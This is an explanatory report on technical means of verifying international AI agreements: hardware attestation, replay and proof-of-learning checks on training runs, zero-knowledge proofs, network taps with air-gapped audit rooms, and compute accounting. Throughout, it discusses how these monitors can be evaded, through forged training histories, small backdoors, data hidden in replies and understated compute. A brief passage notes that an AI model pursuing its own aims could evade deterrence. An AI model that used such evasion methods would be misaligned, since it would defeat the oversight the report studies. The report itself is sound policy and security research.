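Newer commercial hardware has reduced the problem. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes encrypted connections between the GPUs in one system. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. Protecting the whole rack makes it much easier to run a large model privately.

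Training is still harder to verify. A run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 such racks, and a verifier would have to combine their reports into one reliable account of the run. Proponents expect devices to do this by authenticating one another, as in the FlexHEG design. The limit now seems to be mainly engineering.

### Known weaknesses

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of trusted execution environments. Some attacks exploit software errors. Others infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use, disturb its power supply to cause mistakes, or intercept signals between components. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Baker and colleagues note that individuals with small budgets have defeated protections from leading companies, and that chipmakers rarely invite the best outside laboratories to attack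 their products.

Gloria Z replies that finding many flaws doesn't prove a design is hopeless, because complex products always contain errors that take investigators years to find. People could easily bypass the iPhone's secure boot in the early 2010s, for example, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners haven't updated them for several years. Gloria Z also expects AI to help defenders find and fix flaws sooner, though it will help attackers too.

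However, updates cannot repair every flaw, because some are part of the chip itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A government that discovered such a flaw might also keep it secret and exploit it for years.

Ansari argues that critics are wrong to demand hardware that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras that reveal tampering rather than barriers that prevent it. On this view, a verifier could accept imperfect chips if inspectors regularly examined a random sample, because a cheat would have to alter thousands of devices without leaving a trace on most of them. This is a good answer to physical attacks, which take time and skill on each machine, but it does not address software attacks, which could spread across a whole data center and leave the seals intact.

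## Whether a training run can be proved without handing over the model

A chip's signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip. Two other methods check the training run itself. In one, the developer fingerprints its data, code and saved copies of the model during training, and a checker later repeats randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether the results match. In the other, the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the computation was correct, so nobody has to repeat it. Repeating parts of a run takes a manageable amount of computation, but the checker needs the model and the data. A zero-knowledge proof can hide both, but proving a large training run this way still takes far too much computation.

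### A record that a checker can replay

The first method began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues proposed that developers keep training records that someone who stole the finished weights would not have. These include snapshots of the weights at regular intervals, the order in which the model saw its data, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. A checker could pick some pairs of consecutive snapshots, repeat the training between them, and compare the results with the recorded weights.

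Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted the idea to laws and treaties. The problem is harder there, because a government that has trained a forbidden model knows the true history and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost to construct a false one. Shavit's scheme has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer makes a hash commitment to its data and settings.
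2. During training, each chip pauses at random moments while its built-in software fingerprints the part of the model in its memory.
3. Inspectors later examine a random sample of the developer's chips, check them for tampering, and read the fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer must produce a "training transcript", meaning the data, settings and intermediate snapshots that led to those weights.
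5. On a cluster that both sides trust, a program confirms that the transcript matches the earlier commitments, repeats selected segments, and tests whether the run obeyed the rules.

Inspectors would need to examine more chips to catch smaller training runs. A run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy roughly 4,000 H100s for a year. If a company owned 100,000 H100s and each saved a fingerprint about every ten days, inspectors who examined 60 chips a year would have a 90% chance of finding one used in the run. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, they would have to examine about 24,000 chips a year. Shavit also estimated that a worldwide system to detect runs of 10^25 FLOP would need about 232 inspectors if there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

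These figures support the claim that checks on large runs could stay narrow, as Shavit intended. The scheme leaves out personal computers because policing how citizens use them "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit wrote this six months before Belrose and Barnett published their essays. But the scheme has the weakness that Barnett later identified, since the number of inspections rises quickly as the runs that need checking get smaller.

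The fingerprinting software for the chips is still only a design. Scher and Thiergart rated its feasibility as medium and expected it to take one to five years. Researchers have made more progress on replaying the transcript.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a developer's snapshots divide a run into 10,000 segments. A segment is false if the declared data and code would not turn its first snapshot into its last. If a fraction *q* of the segments is false and a checker repeats *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is about

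1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If 1% of a run's 10,000 segments are false and the checker repeats 300 at random, the chance of catching at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only one segment is false, the chance is 300 in 10,000, or 3%. To raise it to 95%, the checker would have to repeat 9,500 segments.

The 95% figure is the relevant one for a treaty that limits the size of training runs or bans whole categories of data. If a developer secretly did much more training than it declared and spread the extra work over many segments, random checks would probably find some of it. If it squeezed the extra work into one segment, the weights would change far more between the snapshots at either end of that segment than between the others. A checker can measure that change for every segment with little work, then repeat the training for the suspicious ones.

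The 3% figure matters for violations that are small by nature, such as inserting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a few pieces of training data are enough to insert one. Random checks are therefore a poor way to assure a foreign government that a model has no backdoor.

Repeating 300 of 10,000 segments takes only 3% of the original computation, but for Grok 4 that would be 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute. This exceeds the EU's threshold for a whole training run. A trusted cluster that checked several such models a year would itself be a large AI data center.

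The developer must also be unable to predict which segments the checker will choose. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a test in which the developer sealed its records before a public source of random numbers selected three of 20 training units for replay. One of the 20 contained a fabricated update. The draw happened to include it, and the replay exposed it. A draw of three would include any given unit only 15% of the time, so the test shows that a checker can recognize a false step, but not that random selection will usually find one.

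### Forged histories

The early proof-of-learning schemes were not secure. Researchers showed that a cheat could fake a training history that passed the checks, for instance by choosing convenient starting weights or tailoring the data so that training appeared to lead to a chosen result. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) is one follow-up paper.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with two main changes in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The first stops the developer from choosing the starting weights and data order. A formula fingerprints every item in the dataset, combines the fingerprints with a short random number, and uses the result to generate both. If the developer later changes one character of the data, the formula produces a completely different order, which no longer fits the snapshots. The developer also can't tailor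 data to the model's current weights, because it must fix the data before training produces them.

The second change is a cheap test for invented snapshots. Language models fit the text they have just seen slightly better than similar text they have never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a piece of text *d* and a snapshot *W*, the test computes

*memorization(d, W) = average error on unseen text − error on d*

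In an honest record, the model's memorization of each batch of data jumps in the first snapshot after it trains on that batch. The checker can look for this pattern in every segment using only 1% of the data. Together, the two new tests add about 1.3% to the compute used for training, not counting any segments the checker repeats.

Choi and colleagues tried these tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They found the same memorization pattern in published snapshots of other models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger models. The tests exposed one record that joined two different runs and another that contained artificial snapshots. Undeclared extra data was harder to find, because a checker cannot test for text it does not know about. But when the researchers added undeclared computer code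 equal to 5% of a segment's data, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the training for that segment confirmed the violation.

Choi and colleagues do not claim that their method is provably secure. They say it would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, and that a cheating developer might combine several kinds of forgery. The method also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the developer cannot commit in advance to data that does not exist yet. This gap has grown more serious since 2023, as developers have come to rely on reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning.

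### When honest machines disagree

Replaying a segment is useful only if an honest replay gives the same answer, and on ordinary AI hardware it usually does not. Chips round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition rounds back to 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different chip models combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) adds that many details of how Nvidia's chips round numbers are unpublished, and small discrepancies can accumulate over a training run until the final weights differ.

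One solution is to accept a replay that comes close enough. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the replayed and declared snapshots by the average distance that training moved the weights during the segment. If the result is below a set tolerance, the segment passes. A tight tolerance would lead to accusations against honest developers, while a loose one would allow small changes to the weights, which could include a backdoor.

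The alternative is to remove the differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh did this by controlling how the trainer and the auditor round intermediate results. They replicated training runs between every pair of three types of Nvidia chip. They also found that a replay can easily go wrong for trivial reasons. Given the same seed, five types of chip produced identical lists of random numbers up to a length of 40,960, but at 40,961 the oldest chip produced a different list.

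OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights from the company Gensyn, has the largest complete training run that outsiders can replay exactly. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and made the random numbers depend only on a seed and a position. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s for about a month. Anyone can repeat a single step on a different machine, even an Apple laptop, and should get exactly the same bits. Checkers don't have to allow for small differences between machines, so one who picks a false step will detect even a tiny change.

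This exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software on the same chips. To save time, the team used low-precision numbers, which made the model perform somewhat worse. The run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, roughly 1/130,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Gensyn also published the model, the data and the code, so the project shows that a run can be replayed, but not that this can be done while keeping the model confidential.

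Exact replay adds less overhead when the checker uses the same type of chip as the developer. *ReplayAudit* reports that all 2,100 steps it tested matched bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, with a loss of about 9% to 13% in speed. These were fine-tuning runs, in which a developer adjusts an existing model with a small amount of new data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang give an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s. But they warn that when developers split each layer of a model across several chips, the settings now available for exact replay reduce communication speed by 64% to 89%.

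The overhead of exact replay therefore looks tolerable, at least for moderately sized models. But nobody has demonstrated it on a training run anywhere near the scale of frontier models, so it is still a laboratory prototype.

### How a proof can replace the replay

A checker can sometimes confirm a calculation without repeating it. Most of the computation in AI models consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. If a developer says that table *A* times table *B* equals table *C*, the checker can choose a random column of numbers *r* and test whether *A* × (*B* × *r*) equals *C* × *r*. This takes far less work than multiplying the tables, and a wrong *C* will almost certainly fail the test. Zero-knowledge systems use more elaborate random tests of this kind on fingerprinted data, so the checker never sees the tables.

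*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) divides these systems by what they prove. Some prove that a particular model produced an answer, some that a developer carried out each training step correctly, and others only that a run or its result has an agreed property.

Proofs of inference have improved rapidly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic says could be one of the tools for checking whether developers comply with requirements to pace AI. FlashProve works on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 401 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion for each token. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a competing method with the same name as Meta's model, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on one H100 to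 prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt, and that checking the proof takes about 21 seconds. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times what running the model requires.

Another new system, Sable, proves a whole reply instead of one token. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times what it takes to produce them. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights. The system is meant for models that are already public.

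Researchers have also tried to reduce the computation needed by proving only part of a model's calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves randomly chosen layers, and has done so once for a model with 70 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a record of a 7-billion-weight model's whole calculation in milliseconds, then opens a small random part of it. zkLLM, an older zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to prove the same model. However, the faster method reveals some of the model's weights to the checker each time, which a laboratory or a government might not accept.

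Most of these systems can only handle whole numbers, so their proofs cover a converted copy of the model. Solberg found that Sable's copy chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. FlashProve's copy differed from the original in 6.8% and 9.4% of cases on two sets of text. A company could avoid this mismatch by serving the converted copy to its customers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider the mismatch acceptable for inference but not for training, where the verifier wants to know which operations the chips performed.

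### Proofs of training are much further behind

To prove a training step, the developer must also show how the model's errors changed its weights, and a full run has many thousands of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs 882 seconds to prove one step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights.

Proofs of fine-tuning cover larger models because the developer can leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves one step of adapter training on models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes about 17 to 31 seconds, depending on the size of the adapter. At 17 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, and a checker could then verify them on a laptop in about an eighth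 of a second.

Liang and colleagues propose proving a model's test score rather than its training. The developer commits to the finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves what score the model achieved. Because the commitment comes first, the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. This might be enough to verify a treaty that required a safety test before release. But it would not show how much compute or which data produced the model, so it could not be used to enforce a cap on training. The time they report for their largest model is the sum of separate measurements of its parts, not the time for a complete proof.

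| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10 million weights | 882 seconds |
| *VeriLoRA* | One adapter step | 13 billion weights, almost all unchanged | 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's score on a test | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds (estimate) |
| Sable | A reply of 4,096 tokens, without hiding the model | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds |
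| FlashProve | One token | 401 billion weights, 16 billion in use | 58.8 seconds |

The companies with the strongest closed models do not publish the models' sizes, but large open models can be used for comparison. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion for each token. FlashProve's model is within a factor of about two and a half of that, so proofs of inference have nearly caught up in size, but not in speed. Proofs of full training are much further behind, since Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, about 40,000 times as many as Kaizen's model. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, a single training step of Llama 3.1 would take more than a year to prove.

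Baker and colleagues estimated that a zero-knowledge proof would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Proving only a sample of the training run would not solve the problem by itself, because at that rate, proving 300 of 10,000 segments would still cost as much as 15,000 complete training runs.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that a different design could avoid this problem. The developer would fingerprint selected intermediate results throughout the run. When a verifier challenged a step, the developer would repeat it on its own chips and produce a zero-knowledge proof that randomly chosen numbers within it matched the earlier fingerprints and followed from the declared calculation. The developer would not have to convert the model to whole numbers, because the proof system would handle the chips' own rounding.

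They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, not counting the cost of generating the proofs, and that a working demonstration would take about 36 months. The complete system is still a design with 13 open problems, and they have not measured its performance. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or models like Kimi K2 that use only some of their weights at a time. The approach is promising because it proves only a small part of the run, but this also means it would probably miss a violation confined to a few steps.

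### Other runs and trusted places

Even a perfect record of one training run cannot rule out a second run elsewhere. Shavit acknowledged this when he suggested that companies voluntarily start publishing fingerprints of their transcripts. This would show that the method works, but not that the companies had trained nothing else.

Shavit's chip inspections would help reveal undeclared training runs, because the developer would have to explain any fingerprint that inspectors found. But the inspections would cover only chips that the verifier knew about and monitored. Shavit expected to exempt some chips at first, because AI training is hard to tell apart from other heavy computing. Accounting for everything a declared site computes requires further records, such as those from network taps.

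Replay also needs a trusted place, such as the neutral data center that Harack and colleagues proposed. Scher and Thiergart say that repeating parts of a training run at such a site can verify practically all of the run's properties, because the operator hands over the whole transcript. The transcript may include personal records as well as the model, so the center could be isolated from outside networks. It would also need hardware that can reproduce the developer's results, which may be difficult if the developer uses chips it designed itself.

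Choi and colleagues suggest a way to make the trusted center smaller. The developer would rerun a disputed segment of training on its own machines, saving snapshots more often. The verifier would pick one of the shorter segments between snapshots, and the developer would repeat the process on it until the remaining segment could be checked with little compute. The center would still need to see that segment of the model's history.

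A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer keep everything on its own machines, but even Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want the verifier to install a network tap in the data center to get independent evidence of the traffic between the chips. Without that evidence, every fingerprint would come from the developer, who could invent a consistent set for a training run that never happened.

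## Whether a data center's work can be checked from sealed records

A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through a cable, would give the verifier evidence that does not come from the developer. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, Naci Cankaya of MIRI proposes using taps to check everything a data center does, instead of one training run at a time.

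The taps would make hash commitments to all traffic entering or leaving the site. The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the owner kept the readable records. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random. Computers in an air-gapped room, connected to the outside only by a few monitored cables, would examine the matching records and release one agreed answer.

Cankaya has in mind an agreement with detailed rules. For instance, the United States and China might allow companies to run only approved models and forbid anyone to use them for fraud or covert influence campaigns. A site's total FLOP would not show whether it had followed such rules, so the taps must capture enough to identify every run of a model.

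### One request, from the user to the verdict

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter to their landlord, and the chatbot runs in a data center under such an agreement.

1. The request reaches the data center, where the company decrypts it as usual. It then crosses a tapped cable on its way to the chips, and the reply returns the same way.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. It cannot tell where one request ends and the next begins.
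3. The hashes leave through an optical fiber that splits in two, so the company and the verifier receive the same signal. The company recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
4. The company stores the text of the request and the reply. It also keeps a list of which hashes belong to which jobs.
5. Weeks later, the verifier happens to choose hashes that cover the letter, and sends its choice into the air-gapped room over a one-way link.
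6. The company supplies the readable records, the model and the settings it used. The room holds three sets of computers: one that the company's side trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set confirms that the records match the hashes.
7. Each set runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded reply. It then checks whether the model was on the approved list and whether the user was doing something forbidden.
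8. The three sets compare their verdicts. If they agree, the answer leaves over a link that both sides can watch. When nothing is wrong, the answer might only repeat the hashes that the verifier chose. After a violation, it could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The company fails outright if it cannot produce records that match the hashes. If the second run gives a different reply, or the three sets of computers produce different results, the two sides have to investigate.

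| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The user | Nothing about the check |
| The company | The request and reply, which it handled anyway, and which records the verifier chose |
| The verifier | The hashes and when they arrived, any general labels the company adds, and the final answer |
| The computers in the room | The request, the reply, the model and its settings |

If each hash covered very little text, the verifier could recover the text by guessing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and several colleagues, calculates that hashing about 100 packets together would make such guessing hopeless.

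Harack and colleagues would send encrypted records to a neutral data center, while Cankaya would keep them at the site where the work was done. Keeping them on site avoids moving secrets, but every site then needs a guarded room. That room would hold the company's model and its customers' conversations, so a leak of even a few bits might matter. The room could be as small as three server racks, which makes strict security more practical there than across a whole data center.

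### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Attestation requires both sides to trust whoever made the chip. Cankaya doubts that rival states ever will. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

In Cankaya's draft, each side therefore uses its own computers, and the two share only simple optical parts. The simplest fiber splitter is made of fused glass strands, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. A message might still be hidden in the timing or color of the light from the verifier's tap, so the company would pass the signal through its own repeater, which turns the light into electricity and back. A second splitter would let the verifier confirm that the repeater had not changed the hashes.

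The air-gapped room also needs powerful AI chips to rerun the models, and these chips are too complex to trust. A small, simple computer would give the chips the user's request but withhold the recorded reply. A tampered chip could not copy a reply it had never received, so it could pass the test only by doing the computation.

Speed of deployment is another reason for this design. New AI chips take years to develop, but Cankaya wants a system that companies can add to existing chips within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10% of the value of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

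The taps themselves could probably meet the looser target. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the parts for taps at the edge of a 200,000-chip site would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times what the site's chatbots produced. That is about 0.01% of the estimated $9.3 billion cost of Colossus 1, an earlier xAI data center. Inside the site, tapping the cables to storage would add 0.3% to 0.5%, and tapping the optical cables between chips would add 0.2% to 1.5%. These figures exclude the air-gapped room, the guards and the records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that hard drives for a year of readable records from 100,000 chips would cost at most €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of such a site.

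The system does not have to be impossible to evade, because a government that wants to remain in the agreement cannot afford to be caught even once. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, that cheating does not pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain. If being caught would cost a government five times what it hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 20% should deter it.

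In one of Cankaya's examples, a company's 200,000 chips serve about 17 billion requests a day and auditors check about 11,000 of them. If five million of the requests were forbidden, auditors would have a 96% chance of checking at least one, but if 50,000 were, the chance would be 3%. Small violations would probably go undetected, as with checks on a training run.

Deterrence also works only on those who fear the consequences, and a reader of the draft pointed out that an AI model pursuing its own aims might not fear them. Its traffic could match every record, because the approved model would have produced it. Cankaya acknowledges that a government could secretly rehearse an attack on a copy of the equipment. The government would still have to defeat every layer of protection at once.

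### Repeating a chatbot's work

The scheme depends on the computers in the room reproducing the reply the user got. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, but a computer generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed. *DiFR* reports that more than 98% of tokens match when the checker uses the same seed as the company.

That is enough to catch a company that uses a different model from the one it declared. In *DiFR*, 300 tokens were almost always enough to recognize a compressed version of a model. The paper also reports a small test of commercial providers of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Anyone can run this check on an open model today because the weights are public. For a secret model, the checker would need something like the air-gapped room.

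A company could hide information in the few tokens that don't match. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that replay checks reduced what an attacker could hide in the replies of a 30-billion-weight model to less than 0.5% of the maximum. But at a very large site, even a small fraction of the traffic is a lot of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* treats information hidden this way as by far the largest leak that remains after the tap has removed hidden signals from the packets' headers and timing.

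Exact replay would close the gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested two widely used model-serving programs without any special settings. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the software, the model's weights and number format, the way the chips divided the work, and the number of requests they processed together. The exceptions were a few models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Of the five conditions, only the number of requests changes constantly, and the company could record it as one extra number at each step.

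Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the checker may not need the same hardware. It correctly predicted a full pass through a model with 4 billion weights. This weakens the objection that a company can always blame small differences on its chips, although the program is still slow and frontier models are far larger.

Training is harder to check than inference. A reader of Cankaya's draft argued that exact replay of training would require companies to freeze or rebuild almost all their software, which would drive serious work to unmonitored hardware. The replays described earlier show that exact replay is possible, but for Gensyn's model it came with a fivefold slowdown. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

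### Adding up a site's computing

A tap at the edge of a site cannot show that the chips ran only the declared jobs, because a company could run a forbidden job inside and send out only a short result. The verifier therefore also needs compute accounting, which means checking that the declared jobs add up to all the work the chips did. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could prove it had trained no model above a certain size by verifying every job it had run and showing that the total matched the capacity of its data centers.

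Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40% of that. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the site performs

10,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^25 FLOP

In this example, a company declares jobs that add up to 10^25 FLOP in a month. The verifier replays a sample of the jobs to confirm their size, then compares the total with readings from power meters and other sensors. If the comparison is accurate to within 5%, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a month could remain unexplained, which is more than GPT-3's training run used. At that rate, the unexplained computation would reach the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's proposed treaty in two months, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months.

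The same percentage error is much more serious at a larger site. At Colossus 2, which has almost 150 times the capacity, a 5% error would leave about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP unexplained every month, more than seven times the EU's threshold. To bring the unexplained amount below 10^24 FLOP a month, the verifier would have to cut the error to about 0.065%.

Power meters alone are unlikely to be that precise. Scher and Thiergart note that the estimate becomes difficult when a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and other kinds, because the same amount of electricity can then support different amounts of computing. The company in the example could also hide about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month by declaring that its chips ran at 40% of full speed when they really ran at 50%. The extra work should raise the power reading, but the company might blame an inefficient program.

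Replay could help settle the question, because processing extra requests alongside the declared ones usually changes how the chips round their results. If a company said its chips had processed four requests at once but they had actually processed eight, the recorded numbers would probably not match the replay. But Cankaya found that some changes in the number of requests left the results identical, so this test would sometimes miss extra work.

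The verifier could also check the chips' memory, since a hidden job has to store its model somewhere. Between declared jobs, the verifier would fill the memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it and time the answers. A chip that had kept a secret model would not have room for all the data, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take longer. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their drives.

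These methods do not yet make a complete accounting system. Cankaya's draft only sketches how to combine them and leaves the details to forthcoming work by other researchers.

### Telling training from inference

An inference cluster constantly exchanges short messages with users, so taps around groups of a few hundred chips could capture most of the traffic that identifies its work. In training, the important traffic passes between the chips, and taps could probably only sample it.

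Optical splitters would miss some of this traffic because they work on glass fiber, and the chips within a rack often communicate over copper. Google can connect more than 9,000 of its chips in a single group, and Cankaya warns that a developer could finish an entire frontier training run without its data crossing a tap placed between such groups. Monitoring copper links would probably require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and at least a year of preparation.

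Other sensors might fill part of the gap. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li used the AI model Claude to judge whether chips were training or running a model, and how large the model was, from measurements of the chips' power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Like the detector that Ansari reviewed, this method would still need to be tested against an operator who disguised the work.

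### Telling a fault from a violation

Cankaya acknowledges that a hash might fail to match because somebody cheated, a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software malfunctioned. Better engineering may not remove this ambiguity. The system will not deter violations if governments can dismiss them as malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every malfunction as a violation.

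*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates, based on Meta's experience training Llama 3, that a site with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Most would be harmless, but someone trying to cheat could fake a few more.

Two readers of the draft were more worried about the AI inspectors that would judge whether a conversation broke the rules. An inspector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 11,000 daily checks would raise about 4,000 false alarms a year. A cheater could hide among them and wait for the verifier to stop taking alarms seriously. One reader added that no diplomatic procedure could identify culprits more reliably than the inspector's error rate allowed.

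How serious this is depends on the rule. Software can check exactly whether a model is on the approved list, but deciding whether a letter is part of a fraud takes judgment, and false alarms would accumulate in such cases.

Cankaya would test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. Both sides would also agree on steps to follow after an alarm, each disclosing more information than the last, until they found the cause. Nobody has yet written this procedure. It would also weaken confidentiality, because the company could clear itself only by revealing more of its records. The verifier could even cause faults deliberately, since each one can convey one bit of secret information. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

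### What has been built so far

Network taps are ordinary commercial products. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices from one manufacturer to capture and time its traffic, and regulators rely on such records to catch traders who hide their behavior. Nuclear researchers have built devices that analyze measurements of a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or fail. But nobody has publicly demonstrated all the parts working together at an AI data center.

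| Part of the system | Stage | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network taps | Commercial use | Stock exchanges and secure government networks |
| Taps that two hostile states could share | Design on paper | A software simulation, with no device yet |
| Approximate replay of chatbot replies | Laboratory prototype, with a small field test | *DiFR* and its test on commercial providers |
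| Exact replay without matching hardware | Laboratory prototype | Cankaya's test on a 4-billion-weight model |
| Air-gapped room with three sets of computers | Design on paper | Nuclear devices that work on a similar principle |
| Compute accounting for a whole site | Design on paper, with early tests of some parts | First memory-wiping experiments by Amodo Design |

The next step would be fairly cheap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that a demonstration tap would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. A first trial would need only one server, one tap and one checking computer. Security specialists would then have to attack the setup, as Cankaya and colleagues recommend.

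The people needed to build this equipment may be scarcer than its parts. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a Berkeley workshop, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, where about 40 people discussed what to build first. The participants found the field short of talent and money, and thought that China had essentially no community working on AI treaty verification. That is a serious gap because Chinese officials would have to be as confident in the equipment as American officials.

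### Recording everything to disclose little

Cankaya says the system preserves users' privacy and discloses only what the parties agreed in advance. This claim is fairly strong against a foreign government. The verifier would hold hashes it could not read, and auditors would examine very few of the records behind them. At the rate in Cankaya's example, someone who sent a chatbot 20 messages a day would have about a 0.5% chance each year that any of them would be checked. Even then, computers in the air-gapped room would read the message, and no foreign official would see it.

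The claim is weaker against the user's own government. The system would require the company to keep a complete, readable record of every user's questions and the chatbot's answers for as long as the agreement specified. A domestic court or intelligence agency could demand that record without needing access to the verification equipment. Many companies already keep such records but can choose to delete them. Under this scheme, a company that deleted a conversation at the user's request might later fail a check because it could not produce the text.

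Private AI services such as Apple's and WhatsApp's would face a more direct conflict, because a company that never has the decryption keys cannot hand over readable records. Cankaya acknowledges that this encryption is an unsolved problem for the taps. Governments might have to exempt these services, leaving a gap in the monitoring, or ban them, removing some of the best protection users now have.

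The parties could also change what they look for by searching old records with new software. Cankaya considers this an advantage, because a cheat cannot know which tricks future inspectors will recognize. It also means that inspectors might test a user's conversation against rules that did not exist when the user wrote it.

Much of this recording is necessary only because Cankaya wants to enforce rules about how people use AI. There would be much less reason to examine conversations under a treaty that only limited the size of training runs. Such a treaty could rely more on compute accounting, or on the slow connections between groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart proposed, which need no record of what users write. Cankaya expects these coarse checks to be too weak against a determined government. If that is right, governments would have to choose between less certain verification and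 an archive of their citizens' conversations.

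## Whether inspectors can be held to agreed limits

A data center fitted with taps and seals would still need human inspectors to count the chips, check that nobody has opened the equipment, and find out why a record does not match. Inspectors on site may also notice things that no hash would reveal, such as how the owner connects and cools its chips. Under managed access, the parties agree beforehand on what inspectors may do, and the host may shield secrets unrelated to the agreement.

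### Limits that inspectors could work under

Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance every training run above a certain size. National law would require laboratories and cloud companies to keep tamper-evident records of how they use their chips. A technical secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and could request managed access if something looked wrong.

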